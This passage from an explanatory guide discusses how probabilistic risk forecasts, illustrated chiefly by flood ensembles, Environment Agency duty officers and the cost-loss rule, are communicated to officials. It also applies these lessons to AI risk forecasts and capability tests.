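# Communicating probabilistic AI risk forecasts to decision makers who want certainty

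## Probabilistic forecasts, warnings and the decisions they serve

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and flood services have adopted them more slowly. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now make them too, for example a 5% chance that criminals will use an AI model to shut down a hospital network within two years. These forecasts are difficult for officials, meaning the people with authority to act on a warning in a government or an organisation at risk, because officials usually have to choose between acting and not acting. A minister, for example, must decide whether to sign an order.

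In a hypothetical case, a forecast on Monday gives a 20% chance that a river will flood a riverside town on Saturday. A duty officer at the Environment Agency, which manages flooding from rivers and the sea in England, must decide whether to order temporary barriers for the town from the agency's national stock. According to the agency's *FAQs regarding Temporary Barrier Deployment* (2020), it works to a lead time of 24 to 48 hours but realistically needs close to 48, partly because someone at national level must first decide whether another place needs the barriers more. Putting them up is quick, and a team of eight can install up to 100 metres an hour, according to a UK government news story, *Flood Forecasting Centre*. The officer could therefore watch the forecast for about three more days, but other towns might request the same stock in the meantime.

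For *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?*, Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues (2020) interviewed six of the agency's duty officers in 2018 and learned that preparations start to build in earnest five days ahead. One officer worried that probabilities would only pass the judgement on to the last person in the chain, for whom it still has to "come to a yes or no".

### How 51 model runs become a percentage

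A weather model computes the future state of the atmosphere from its present state, which nobody knows exactly, and small errors at the start grow day by day. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses 51 runs. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, one run, the control, starts from the unaltered estimate of the atmosphere, while the other 50 start from altered versions and also vary the model's physics. ECMWF makes these runs twice a day, and they extend 15 days ahead. The control is on average more accurate than any other single run, but on its own it doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

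For a flood, hydrologists feed the rainfall from each run into a model of the river, which gives them 51 possible river levels for Saturday. If ten of the 51 top the bank, the chance of flooding is about 20%. Because 51 runs cannot cover everything the weather might do, they cannot show that a flood is impossible or certain. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* suggests reading "no run shows it" as perhaps a 1–2% chance. The percentage also doesn't show why the flood is uncertain. Ten runs may bring a storm straight over the catchment while 41 send it elsewhere, or all 51 may bring showers that only sometimes line up over the river. A forecaster can and should tell the officer which it is, because the storm's track may become clear by Wednesday, while the position of the showers may not.

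The Environment Agency did not yet use probabilistic river forecasts when Arnal and colleagues did their interviews. Its forecasters ran two scenarios, a best estimate and a reasonable worst case, and the officers were waiting for a probabilistic system then in development.

A 20% chance of serious flooding is high for a forecast made five days ahead. Serious flooding needs heavy rain in the right place, usually on ground that is already wet, and the forecast runs still disagree about where the rain will fall. Only a few put it over this town. As Saturday approaches, the runs agree more closely, and the share showing a flood moves towards 100% or, much more often, towards zero. By the time the probability is high, there may be less than the 48 hours needed for the barriers. In *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* (1991), the meteorologist Allan Murphy noted that the probabilities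 of rare and severe events seldom reach high values, and proposed giving users the usual chance of the event for comparison. If the river floods on one Saturday in a hundred at this time of year, then 20% is twenty times the normal risk. Murphy also suggested using odds, which here are 1 to 4 compared with the usual 1 to 99, a ratio of about 25.

Some disasters have first appeared in forecasts as low probabilities. ECMWF (2013) reports that its ensemble gave a 25% chance of a severe windstorm over the north-eastern United States nine and a half days before Superstorm Sandy came ashore in New Jersey in 2012. Sandy had not yet formed. This example was picked after the fact, though, and if ECMWF's percentages were accurate, three out of four such forecasts would not have been followed by a severe windstorm. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement user guide* (2022), which explains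 the daily five-day flood assessment for England and Wales, says that forecasters rarely flag a very low likelihood of a severe flood, and that when they do, it is often at longer lead times, to give early notice.

ECMWF advises against extrapolating a trend from successive forecasts. If the forecast probability of a flood on Saturday was 10% two days ago, 15% yesterday and 20% today, the officer may expect it to keep rising towards 50%, but the next forecast could equally well stay level or fall. Forecasters should generally use the latest figure as it stands.

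### Warnings, false alarms and missed floods

The 20% is a forecast. It becomes a warning when somebody uses it to tell a particular person or body that a danger may call for action, as when a forecaster rings the officer to say that the town may need barriers by Saturday. Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a vocabulary for people who work on weather and flood warnings, measures it to the *expected* onset, which works only if the forecaster can name a day. Here the lead time is five days, and the barriers take two of them. Some rivers rise too fast to allow that much time. The Environment Agency's *Temporary flood barriers* (2020) explains that the agency considered the river's response time when it chose possible barrier sites along the Thames.

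A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event, and a missed event is one that happens without a warning. Something close to a missed event occurred in February 2020, when Storm Ciara flooded one community before any barriers went up. According to the Environment Agency, the forecast river levels were below its triggers, which are thresholds linked in advance to specific actions. When it became clear that the river would reach the triggers, there was too little time left to install the barriers safely.

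To sort warnings into these categories, everyone has to agree on what counts as the event. The World Meteorological Organization's manual *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) calls for the place, the period and an exact definition to be stated beforehand. The choice of period changes the probability a good deal. In an example from ECMWF, heavy rain has a 30% chance on each of three days and a 70% chance at some point over the three. Both statements can be true of the same weather, but the second sounds much more like a reason to act.

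Suppose that over some years the agency receives 380 five-day forecasts like Monday's for towns like this one. The chance of flooding is 5% in 280 of them, 20% in 80 and 50% in 20. If these percentages are accurate, 14, 16 and 10 floods follow respectively, 40 in total. The agency's experience then depends on its threshold for issuing a warning. If the threshold is 20%, it issues 100 warnings.

| Warn when the chance is at least | Warnings | Floods that followed | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Missed floods |
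|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 30 |
| 20% | 100 | 26 | 74 | 74% | 14 |
| 5% | 380 | 40 | 340 | 89% | 0 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings after which no event happens, so for the middle row it is 74 divided by 100. Lowering the warning threshold from 50% to 20% catches 16 more floods and adds 64 false alarms. Lowering it again catches the last 14 floods and adds another 266 false alarms. The best row depends on the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than waiting, which in turn depends on what barriers and floods cost.

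The table also shows that good forecasts can have a high false alarm ratio. Of the 80 warnings at exactly 20%, 64 are false alarms, as a 20% probability implies. An official who concludes after a dozen dry Saturdays that the forecasters are exaggerating the risk has misread the forecasts, though a forecaster who never mentioned the 80% chance that nothing would happen is partly responsible.

Real forecasts show a similar pattern. The WMO manual gives results for Madagascar, where forecasters in Pretoria rated the risk of more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours as low, medium or high. The data cover 211 cases between November 2008 and June 2009, and rain exceeded 50 mm in 50 of them. Warning at low risk or above would have produced 69 warnings, 34 of them false alarms, and missed 15 events. Warning at medium or above would have cut the false alarms to 18 and raised the misses only to 19, which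 looks like a good trade. Warning only at high risk would have left just 4 false alarms but 37 misses, nearly three quarters of the heavy rain events. The trade-off is uneven, and the only way to see where a higher threshold becomes a bad trade is to count both kinds of error.

The false alarm ratio is often confused with the false alarm *rate*, and both the WMO manual and the US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* distinguish the two. The rate divides false alarms by all the occasions on which nothing happened. For Madagascar at the lowest warning threshold, the ratio is 34 out of 69 warnings, or 49%, while the rate is 34 out of 161 dry cases, or 21%. A forecaster who wants to look good will prefer the rate, but the ratio shows how often an officer who acts on the warnings sends out lorries for nothing.

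All of this depends on the 20% being accurate. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen; the WMO manual calls it reliability. If floods had followed 32 of the 80 forecasts of 20% instead of 16, the forecasters' "20%" would have meant 40%, and the officer would have been right to treat it as 40%. Checking this takes a large sample, because the 20% could have been sound whether or not the town floods on Saturday. Weather ensembles are not perfectly calibrated. ECMWF says that their low probabilities are often too low and their high ones too high, and that statistical correction against past results can improve them.

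Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, as when the ensemble gives 20% and a second method gives 2%. The duty officers whom Arnal and colleagues studied face a similar problem, because they have both a river model and tables that predict the peak at one gauge from the peak upstream. When the model shows flooding and the tables do not, borderline calls become "really tricky to make", according to an agency colleague who helped with the study. An officer with a well-checked 20% can compare it with an action threshold, but if the two methods give 2% and 20%, the threshold may fall between them.

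### Three kinds of AI warning

Officials hear about dangers from AI in different forms, and the flood vocabulary fits some of them better than others. The most familiar form is a forecast in which experts or practised forecasters estimate the probability of an event by some date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, drew on forecasts and scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Such a forecast resembles the 20% flood forecast, but it usually covers years rather than a single Saturday. A 10% chance of an event "by 2030" gives no expected onset, so the lead time is unknown.

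Other warnings come from tests of a model's dangerous abilities, such as whether it can help somebody attack a computer network. Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a finding is closer to a report of sodden ground upstream than to a flood forecast, because it shows that harm may have become easier but not how likely it is. False alarms are also harder to identify. Flood barriers do not stop the rain, so the officer still learns on Saturday whether the flood came. If a developer adds safeguards and no novice builds a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been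 much help.

Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. For instance, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Such a report comes too late for the first victim, but it can warn others, like news of flooding in the next town upriver, and its value depends on how quickly it reaches them. Several jurisdictions have set up frameworks for reporting AI incidents since January 2025, too recently for Bengio and colleagues to judge their usefulness.

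AI differs from weather in ways that affect all of these warnings. ECMWF runs its ensemble four times a day and can compare each forecast with observations within about two weeks, so it soon has enough cases to check calibration. Few AI forecasts have come due, and the worst outcomes have no past cases to count. Nobody has a physical model of AI's effects to run 51 times, as ECMWF does for weather. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use. An AI probability is therefore mostly the judgement of whoever gave it, which leaves experts room to dispute it. The people giving these probabilities are often developers, who compete with other firms to release quickly. They know which safety problems arose in training and how the model did on internal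 tests, but they keep much of this private. Outsiders can't easily repeat their work to check it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

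## Find out who decides and how they have treated probabilities before

When European flood services began receiving probabilistic forecasts from a shared European system, most did little with them beyond watching their rivers more closely, even though flood forecasts are far easier to check than AI forecasts. According to interviews with the people involved, much of this was due to features of their jobs, such as which decisions were theirs, how far ahead their duties reached and who would blame them for a mistake. A forecaster can find out most of this about decision makers before sending them a forecast.

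### What flood services did with European warnings

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), which the European Commission manages, forecasts river floods up to ten days ahead. Twice a day it feeds four weather forecasts, including ECMWF's 51-run ensemble, into a model of Europe's rivers. According to its user guide, EFAS cannot warn the public because only member states may issue flood warnings. Its real-time forecasts therefore go only to its partners, which decide whether to act on them. The partners are mainly national and regional authorities that are legally responsible for flood forecasting or have a national role in managing floods.

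Demeritt, Cloke and colleagues (2007) ran an early test of how operational flood forecasters read an ensemble. They put forecasters from across Europe into small groups, gave them various combinations of data from real events, asked them to work as they would on duty and then gave them a questionnaire. The researchers concluded that flood forecasters may not understand risk and uncertainty in the way the promoters of ensembles intend. Meteorologists developed the method for weather forecasting, while flood forecasters usually have to decide whether to issue a warning. Because nobody's reputation is at stake in an exercise, the test is better evidence of how people read a forecast than of what they would do about one.

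*Challenges in communicating and using ensembles in operational flood forecasting* (Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues, 2010) describes later interviews in which flood forecasters expressed varied and sometimes contradictory views of what ensembles were good for. The forecasters also often doubted that the people who received their forecasts could understand an ensemble or use it properly.

The widest study of what partners did with real warnings is Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues (2013), *The European Flood Alert System and the communication, perception, and use*, which uses the system's name at the time. The researchers visited 25 forecasting centres, collected feedback at training workshops and interviewed 69 forecasters, civil protection officials and policymakers in 17 countries. Flood forecasters generally welcomed the warnings as a sort of "pre-alert" that made them more vigilant. But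 in most cases, a European warning did not by itself lead to further preparation, or to earlier warnings for the public or emergency services.

That averages about four interviews per country, too few to compare one national service with another. The pattern across countries is better supported, but it is less damning than it first looks. When there is a 20% chance of a flood five days away, watching more closely takes almost no money or effort and may be the right response, unless preparations such as moving barriers cannot wait.

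*Probabilistic forecasting and the reshaping of flood risk management* (Michaels, 2015) reviews this research from the practitioner's side and points to the legal duty of European flood agencies to protect public safety. The agencies historically met this duty with warnings 0 to 48 hours ahead, in time for people to evacuate. They therefore demanded a level of confidence that is easier to reach at short range than several days ahead. Forecasts three to ten days ahead are more useful for limiting damage, which was not the agencies' focus. Policymakers asked for warnings that were both earlier and more certain, but forecasters could not provide both.

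Some agencies also feared being blamed if they acted on a European warning that proved wrong. Flood forecasters believed that civil protection authorities preferred "deterministic forecasts issued with a high degree of certainty", meaning a single predicted outcome with no probabilities. This evidence is partly second-hand, because it reports what forecasters thought their users wanted. Michaels also cites work in which users appreciated probabilities and preferred to judge the situation for themselves.

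EFAS now sets a fairly high threshold for formal notifications, its warnings to partners. According to Casado Rodríguez in *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications*, the river basin must cover at least 1,000 square kilometres, the flood must be at least two days away, and the river must have at least a 50% chance of exceeding a level it reaches about once in five years. If the chance is at least 40% but the case fails one of the other rules, such as the minimum basin size, EFAS sends an informal notification. Casado Rodríguez reports that formal notifications are more likely to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm. A 50% threshold tends to have that effect, as it did in the hypothetical record of 380 flood forecasts.

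Partners still use the system mostly for short-range forecasts. *Co-Design and Co-Production of Flood Forecast Products* (Matthews, Cloke and colleagues, 2023) describes a September 2022 workshop where users answered questions about one EFAS product, a forecast for individual river gauges that the system corrects against recent measurements. More than 70% used it mainly for floods in the next five days, and only 2 of 14 used it for floods more than ten days away. All of them combined it with other forecasts. In group discussions, participants agreed that flood thresholds set by the partners would be more useful than the system's own, partly because they would match local decisions. About 40 people attended, and they had chosen this session from several, so they were probably among the keener users.

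The latest survey of partners is somewhat more encouraging. *European Flood Awareness System Flash Flood Products* (Sprokkereef, 2026) reports that 83% of partners rated the added value of EFAS flash flood notifications as high or very high in 2025, the best result since 2017, even though they also reported missed events and false alarms. EFAS issued 1,517 of these notifications that year. The threshold is a 30% chance, lower than for larger rivers, but the lead time is at most 48 hours, when flood services have always been most ready to act. Sprokkereef doesn't give the number of respondents. The report also doesn't describe what partners did after receiving the notifications, so it can't show that they now prepare earlier in response to a probability.

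### Six duty officers in England

Arnal and colleagues studied how officers in one agency see the decision to issue a flood warning. They interviewed duty officers at three Environment Agency centres, covering Yorkshire, the Thames, and Solent and South Downs. At each centre they spoke to a forecasting officer, who turns national forecasts into local river levels, and a flood warning officer, who works out what those levels mean on the ground and decides whether to issue a warning. They interviewed each pair together because they expected a forecaster alone to leave out the practical implications and a warning officer alone to lack the forecasting expertise. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes. All six officers had several years' experience and did this work on top of their ordinary jobs, on call for a week at a time.

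The officers may hear of a possible wet spell a month ahead, but serious preparations begin five days out. From then, a high risk rating for the county from the Flood Forecasting Centre is likely to prompt the forecasting officer to run the local river model. When thundery showers are forecast, which can drop a lot of rain in a short time, the officer may also raise the forecast rainfall by hand, for example by 200% over six hours, to see what the river would do. The forecasting officer usually contacts the warning officer only once confident of what the model shows. The warning officer adds local knowledge, such as a fallen tree in the channel or a town that has flooded several times before.

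Agency guidelines encourage officers to issue warnings based on forecasts where possible. In practice, officers mostly rely on radar and river gauges, and a warning normally goes out between half an hour and six hours before the flood. Monday's 20% forecast therefore has almost no bearing on the public warning, and the warning officer can do little with it until Friday night. A forecaster who passes it only to that officer misses others in the agency who can use it earlier, such as the managers who prepare staff and equipment in each area and the national team that can send help from elsewhere.

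The officers already deal with uncertainty, largely through experience and conversation. One described rivers whose forecasts are always wrong in the same way, so staff delay the predicted peak by a day and lower it slightly. A warning officer explained that an experienced colleague has probably made this correction already, while a newer one may just be reading the forecast off the screen. If both officers correct it, "we could end up getting it too low". The same can happen to a probability. If a forecaster cuts 30% to 20% out of caution and the official's adviser halves it for the same reason, the official will base the decision on 10%, although nobody worked out that figure from the evidence.

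Centres also differ in how much evidence they want before issuing an alert. Staff in one town would issue a flood alert on rainfall alone, while those in another generally waited for the river to rise. One warning officer, whose team had always learned to go by what was happening, said that officers "get marked" on whether a flood followed. The agency does not grade its officers, but it keeps a database that scores each warning on whether flooding occurred and whether the warning came too late, among other things. The database leaves out the forecast the officer had at the time, so an officer who warned on a sound 40% forecast and saw no flood looks the same in the records as one who warned on a hunch. Past floods also affect decisions. After severe flooding one Boxing Day, according to a forecasting officer, some areas were "jumpy" the next time because they didn't want to be caught out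 again.

Several officers thought that probabilistic forecasts would not make it easier to decide whether to issue a warning, which was the hardest part of the job. One forecasting officer said that on fast rivers a single scenario in a hundred might call for a warning, and somebody would still have to decide. Councils also have to justify their spending. Putting staff on standby for a weekend is expensive, but a council can defend the cost if the agency says that a flood is coming. A warning officer expected some councils to resent a forecast in "shades of grey" because it would force the decision on them. They would then face blame for spending money if the town stayed dry and for spending too little if it flooded.

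The decision is somewhat less binary than the officers' complaints suggest, as Arnal and colleagues point out. An officer can change a rota, request pumps or brief a council long before deciding on a public warning. One of the officers most worried about making the final call also saw how a range of outcomes could help, since "you probably warn for the lowest one and plan for the highest one". Much of the preparation can therefore go ahead on a probability that would not justify a public warning.

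The officers asked mainly for practical help. One wanted to know what to do with the extra information and which parts to pass on to whom. Others hoped for the same displays in every centre and time to gain confidence in the new system. One warned that people would leave these voluntary roles if the forecasts made decisions too stressful. Arnal and colleagues turned these concerns into 13 recommendations, including written guidance on how confident a forecast must be for each action, instructions for when two sources disagree, joint training for the two kinds of officer, and a period of running the old and new systems side by side. The agency began researching probabilistic river forecasts in 2008. In April 2026, staff were still testing ensembles in its local river models, according to the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2027* (2026).

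Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that six people can't speak for the Environment Agency. An agency employee who helped design the study chose the participants, and the sample was too small for the researchers to report how many people held each view. The officers had not used the system they were discussing, and a few had heard of it only days earlier. The interviews are good evidence of what officers feared and how they worked in 2018, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave when given a real probability.

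### A prediction market that few reports cited

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, for example one dollar if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. The intelligence market used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, and that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one interviewee estimated that finished reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. Its funding ran out in 2020.

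Researchers in a second programme asked volunteers for probabilities directly and gave more weight to those with the best records. The resulting forecasts were even more accurate, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use them in a finished report.

To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals with a median of 12 years in government. Their posts ranged from regional analyst to ambassador and National Security Advisor. The researchers sorted the answers under five possible barriers, and an answer could fall under more than one.

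| Barrier | Share of 25 interviewees | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office had the job of putting them into use |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers did not see how a numerical probability would help them act |
| Doubts about value | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know how accurate the forecasts had been |
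| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new tool |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they did not know |

The first three figures stand for 15, 14 and 12 people, so their order means little. The gap between them and the last two, which stand for two people each, is much harder to put down to chance. Another reason for caution is that the researchers inferred the barriers partly from proposed remedies, using answers to a question about the best way to make new forecasting programmes permanent. They also recruited through people already connected with forecasting projects, and they think their interviewees' views probably differ from those of intelligence staff in general. Officials who ignored the market because they had never heard of it are probably missing from the sample entirely.

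The interviewees' comments explain more than the percentages do. One interviewee doubted that high-stakes foreign policy choices often depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is right when the official would do the same thing at either figure. If some action becomes worthwhile at 30%, the difference matters a great deal, but someone has to tell the official about that action. Another interviewee thought the designers had aimed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A third described intelligence readers who struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the market did not collect systematically.

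One interviewee speculated that middle managers feared numerical forecasts because these would record their mistakes. No office wanted the prediction market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on for a while and then returned it to the research agency that had built it. That agency decided that running a permanent service was outside its remit. Most of those who complained about lack of interest thought that one senior supporter, ideally with control of a budget, could have changed this. When asked directly, 60% of interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though opponents expected this to become a box-ticking exercise.

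This case is in one respect more discouraging than the floods, because the people around the market made little use of it even though it had a good record. Accuracy matters, but demonstrating it does not by itself give people a reason to use a forecast.

### Why officials wait, and whether the same reasons apply to AI

None of these interviewees was dealing with a warning about AI, so applying their reasons to ministers, regulators or AI companies is an inference, and it is stronger for some reasons than for others.

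Fear of blame almost certainly affects how officials treat AI forecasts. Michaels observes that whoever turns a probability into a decision takes responsibility for that judgement, and that the outcome then determines who is blamed. With AI, officials may be even more inclined to wait. An official who delays a model's release imposes a cost on a company that will complain at once, and if no disaster follows, the official will find it hard to show that the delay prevented anything. If the forecast covers several years, an official who waits may well have left the job before anyone knows the outcome. A serious incident could make officials more inclined to act for a time, much as the Boxing Day floods did for some English duty officers.

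The flood services had a clear legal duty, which led them to concentrate on the last 48 hours. Researchers at the University of Reading, writing about the July 2021 floods, argue that official thresholds can also favour certainty, because they authorise action only once the risk counts as imminent. With AI, the more common problem is likely to be that no office considers the matter its own, as happened with the prediction market. In the earlier example of a 5% chance that criminals use AI to shut down a hospital network, the network's security manager can improve its backups, a health minister can pay for better defences across the country, and the model's developer can restrict what the model will do. Each could reasonably regard the forecast as mainly a problem for the other two.

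It is harder to judge how decision makers have treated probabilities before. *Weather Forecasts Are for Wimps* (Steve Rayner, Denise Lach and Helen Ingram, 2005) examines why water managers in California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington, DC, area made little use of seasonal climate forecasts. The managers usually blamed the forecasts' poor reliability, but they could seldom show that they knew how the forecasts had performed, or say consistently how reliable a forecast would have to be for them to use it. The paper attributes their reluctance mostly to institutions, including conservative organisations, a tradition of relying on dams and other large works, and political risks for anyone who tried something new.

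Few officials have decades-old routines for dealing with AI, so there is less habit to overcome. They may still cite unreliability when the real obstacle is something else. But an official who calls an AI forecast unreliable has a much better case than the water managers did, because so few AI forecasts can be checked yet.

AI forecasts are probably the most likely to reach decision makers without an action attached. Research that Michaels cites found that decision makers' willingness to accept a warning depends a good deal on whether they can see a feasible and affordable response. A duty officer who hears "20% by Saturday" can at least think of putting up barriers, but a minister who hears "10% by 2030" may not be able to think of anything to do. Capability thresholds are a partial exception, but only for the developer, because a test result sent to a minister doesn't come with a plan.

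### What to ask a recipient before sending a forecast

Most of these reasons come out if somebody asks, preferably before there is anything urgent to report. It's worth talking to people in pairs, as Arnal and colleagues did. Here the pair would be the official and the adviser who will read the forecast first, because each knows things that the other leaves out. Other offices may work differently, so one pair's account may not apply to them. If there is time for only one question, the second on this list is probably the most useful.

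1. What can you decide yourself, and who else has to agree? The duty officer who wants barriers, for example, needs national approval. If the recipient can only pass the forecast on, the forecaster should find out to whom, and should probably be talking to that person as well.

2. What would you do at 5% that you wouldn't do at 1%, and what would you do at 20%? If the answer is "nothing" at every figure, the number won't help this person, however accurate it is. There may be a smaller step that neither side has considered, such as a briefing or a change to a rota. Otherwise the forecast belongs with somebody else.

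3. When would it be too late to do that? For barriers the answer is about 48 hours before the flood. For AI it might be the date of a model's release or the end of a budget round, and a forecast that arrives a week afterwards is useless even if it is right.

4. When did somebody last give you a probability, and what happened? A particular case is better than a general opinion about uncertainty, since people are poor at predicting how they would use a forecast they have never seen. The answer may also bring up an old false alarm or a missed event that still affects how the office reacts.

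5. How sure would you need to be before acting? Some officials will give a figure, and the forecaster can then discuss whether any forecast could reach it in time. Others will say that they need "better evidence" without being able to say what would count, as the water managers did. In that case it makes sense to go back to the first two questions before spending months on improving the forecast.

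6. If you act and nothing happens, who will ask you why? And who will ask if you wait and it does happen? An auditor, a parliamentary committee and a newspaper will want different things. The official may need a dated document that records the probability and the reasons for it, which is just what the Environment Agency's database of warnings leaves out.

7. Who will handle the number before it reaches you, and do they usually adjust it? This guards against the double correction that the English duty officers described. The forecaster should also tell the recipient about any allowance for caution that is already in the figure.

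8. Who takes over when you are away or change jobs? English duty officers hand over every week, and they have a rota for it. A forecast about AI may run for five years, longer than many officials stay in one post, and a successor who has never heard of it will have to start again from the first question.

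## Work out how likely is likely enough to act

Even if the duty officer knows who must approve the barriers and when it will be too late to send them, the officer still has to decide whether a 20% chance of flooding is high enough to act on. That depends on what the barriers cost and how much damage they would prevent in a flood. In a simple case, dividing the cost by the damage prevented gives the probability above which sending them is worthwhile.

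### The cost-loss rule

In this illustrative example, sending the barriers costs £20,000 (C) and a flood would do £400,000 of damage (L). The barriers cannot cover every street, so on average they prevent only half of the damage (e = 0.5). The chance of a flood is p.

Without barriers, the expected loss is pL. With barriers, the agency pays C whether or not the river floods, and the town still expects to lose the part that the barriers don't protect, p(1 − e)L. Sending them is cheaper when

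C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the action threshold:

p > C/(eL)

With these figures, the threshold is £20,000 divided by £200,000, or 10%. In a 51-run ensemble, five runs are 9.8% of the total and six are 11.8%, so the officer needs at least six runs to show a flood before acting.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, derive the simplest version, in which acting prevents the whole loss and the threshold is C/L. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a version for partial protection, C/(L + C − M), where M is the cost of the precautions plus the damage the flood still causes. Here M is £220,000 and the threshold is again 10%. This version is useful when an official knows M from an earlier flood but not the share of damage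 that the precautions prevented.

If the chance of flooding is 15% on each of 100 occasions, the agency can expect 15 floods on average. Sending barriers every time costs £2.0m, and the floods still do £3.0m of damage, for a total of £5.0m. If the agency never sends them, the floods do £6.0m of damage. Always sending barriers therefore saves £1.0m, even though the town stays dry on 85 of the 100 occasions.

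The hypothetical record of 380 five-day forecasts, in which 40 floods occurred, gives the same picture when the officer sends barriers after every warning:

| Act when the chance is at least | Spent on barriers | Flood damage | Total | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | £0 | £16.0m | £16.0m | – |
| 50% | £0.4m | £14.0m | £14.4m | 50% |
| 20% | £2.0m | £10.8m | £12.8m | 74% |
| 5% | £7.6m | £8.0m | £15.6m | 89% |

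Under the cheapest policy, 74% of warnings are false alarms. An agency that promised to keep that share below half would pay £1.6m more.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same calculation to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding to a shout costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore shout when he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, which means up to 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. On this reading, the boy may have been right to shout, and his mistake was assuming the villagers had done the calculation.

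### Thresholds in flood services

The Environment Agency paid for a guide to this kind of calculation, *Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013), which illustrates possible methods rather than setting a fixed procedure. For cheap actions, Dale and Wicks suggest that staff agree a threshold based on local knowledge. For more expensive ones, they suggest dividing the cost of the action by the damage it would avoid, which is the rule above.

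In one of their examples, a sluice gate protects ten properties. Closing it costs £6,000, mostly through disruption, and avoids about £300,000 of damage, so the threshold is 2%. In another, warning a community with 15 homes at risk of flooding costs about £10,000. Half of that falls on the public, because Dale and Wicks assume that 50 people will each spend £100 on precautions. With less than eight hours' notice, they expect the warning to prevent only 9% of the damage, or £45,000, so the threshold is 22%.

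For warnings more than eight hours ahead, the estimated saving is 19%. If the other figures stay the same, the threshold would fall to about 11%, so a warning with a longer lead time is justified at half the probability. This suits early forecasts, which tend to give lower probabilities.

Thresholds can be very sensitive to guesses about damage. For the Thames Barrier, Dale and Wicks use an indicative cost of £100,000 per closure and count only the benefit to nine riverside areas of west London. Their estimate of the average damage avoided ranges from £200,000 to £630,000, mainly because they were unsure how high the water must rise before homes flood. The threshold is therefore between 16% and 50%. In marginal cases, they let an officer overrule the calculation, for example because a festival has filled the flood plain with campers, as long as the officer records the reason.

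The thresholds that national services use for public warnings are mostly higher than these. Busker, Rodriguez Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing flood forecasting and early warning systems in northwestern Europe*, interviewed 14 experts from the countries hit by the July 2021 floods. The Dutch weather service, KNMI, convenes a team from transport and crisis bodies when it sees more than a 60% chance of weather that calls for an orange or red warning, and it can alert the team up to a week ahead at 30%. Belgium's weather service issues a warning when more than 65% of forecast runs exceed a rainfall limit over more than a quarter of a province. River forecasters in Wallonia have no fixed threshold and rely on expert judgement.

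Under the cost-loss rule, a 60% threshold suits someone whose precautions cost 60% as much as the damage they would prevent. Few precautions against severe flooding are that expensive. Roulston and Smith made this point about the UK Met Office, which at the time also used 60% for its early warnings. They suggested that a higher threshold might still make sense if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. A public warning also reaches thousands of people with different thresholds, because their precautions range from moving a car uphill, which costs almost nothing, to closing a factory for a day, which costs a great deal. Any single threshold is wrong for most of them, which is a good reason to publish the probability as well.

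High thresholds work especially badly for the worst floods, because forecasts of them may never reach 60% while there is still time to prepare. The Belgian service partly addresses this. When between 15% and 65% of runs reach the limit for one colour over enough of a province, it can issue the colour below. A smaller chance of a worse event can then lead to the same warning as a larger chance of a milder one, as the rule implies it should.

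### Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but on Monday the duty officer can also wait. The barriers need about 48 hours, so Thursday's forecast will still arrive in time. Suppose that by then the 20% will have either risen to 65% or fallen to 5%, with a one in four chance of 65%.

If the officer sends the barriers on Monday, the expected cost is £60,000, made up of £20,000 for the barriers and £40,000 for the 20% chance of £200,000 in damage they cannot prevent. If the officer waits, there is a 75% chance that Thursday's forecast is 5%, in which case the officer does nothing and the expected loss is £20,000. Otherwise, the officer sends the barriers on Thursday and the expected cost is £150,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore £52,500, which is £7,500 less than acting on Monday, even though Monday's 20% forecast is twice the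 threshold.

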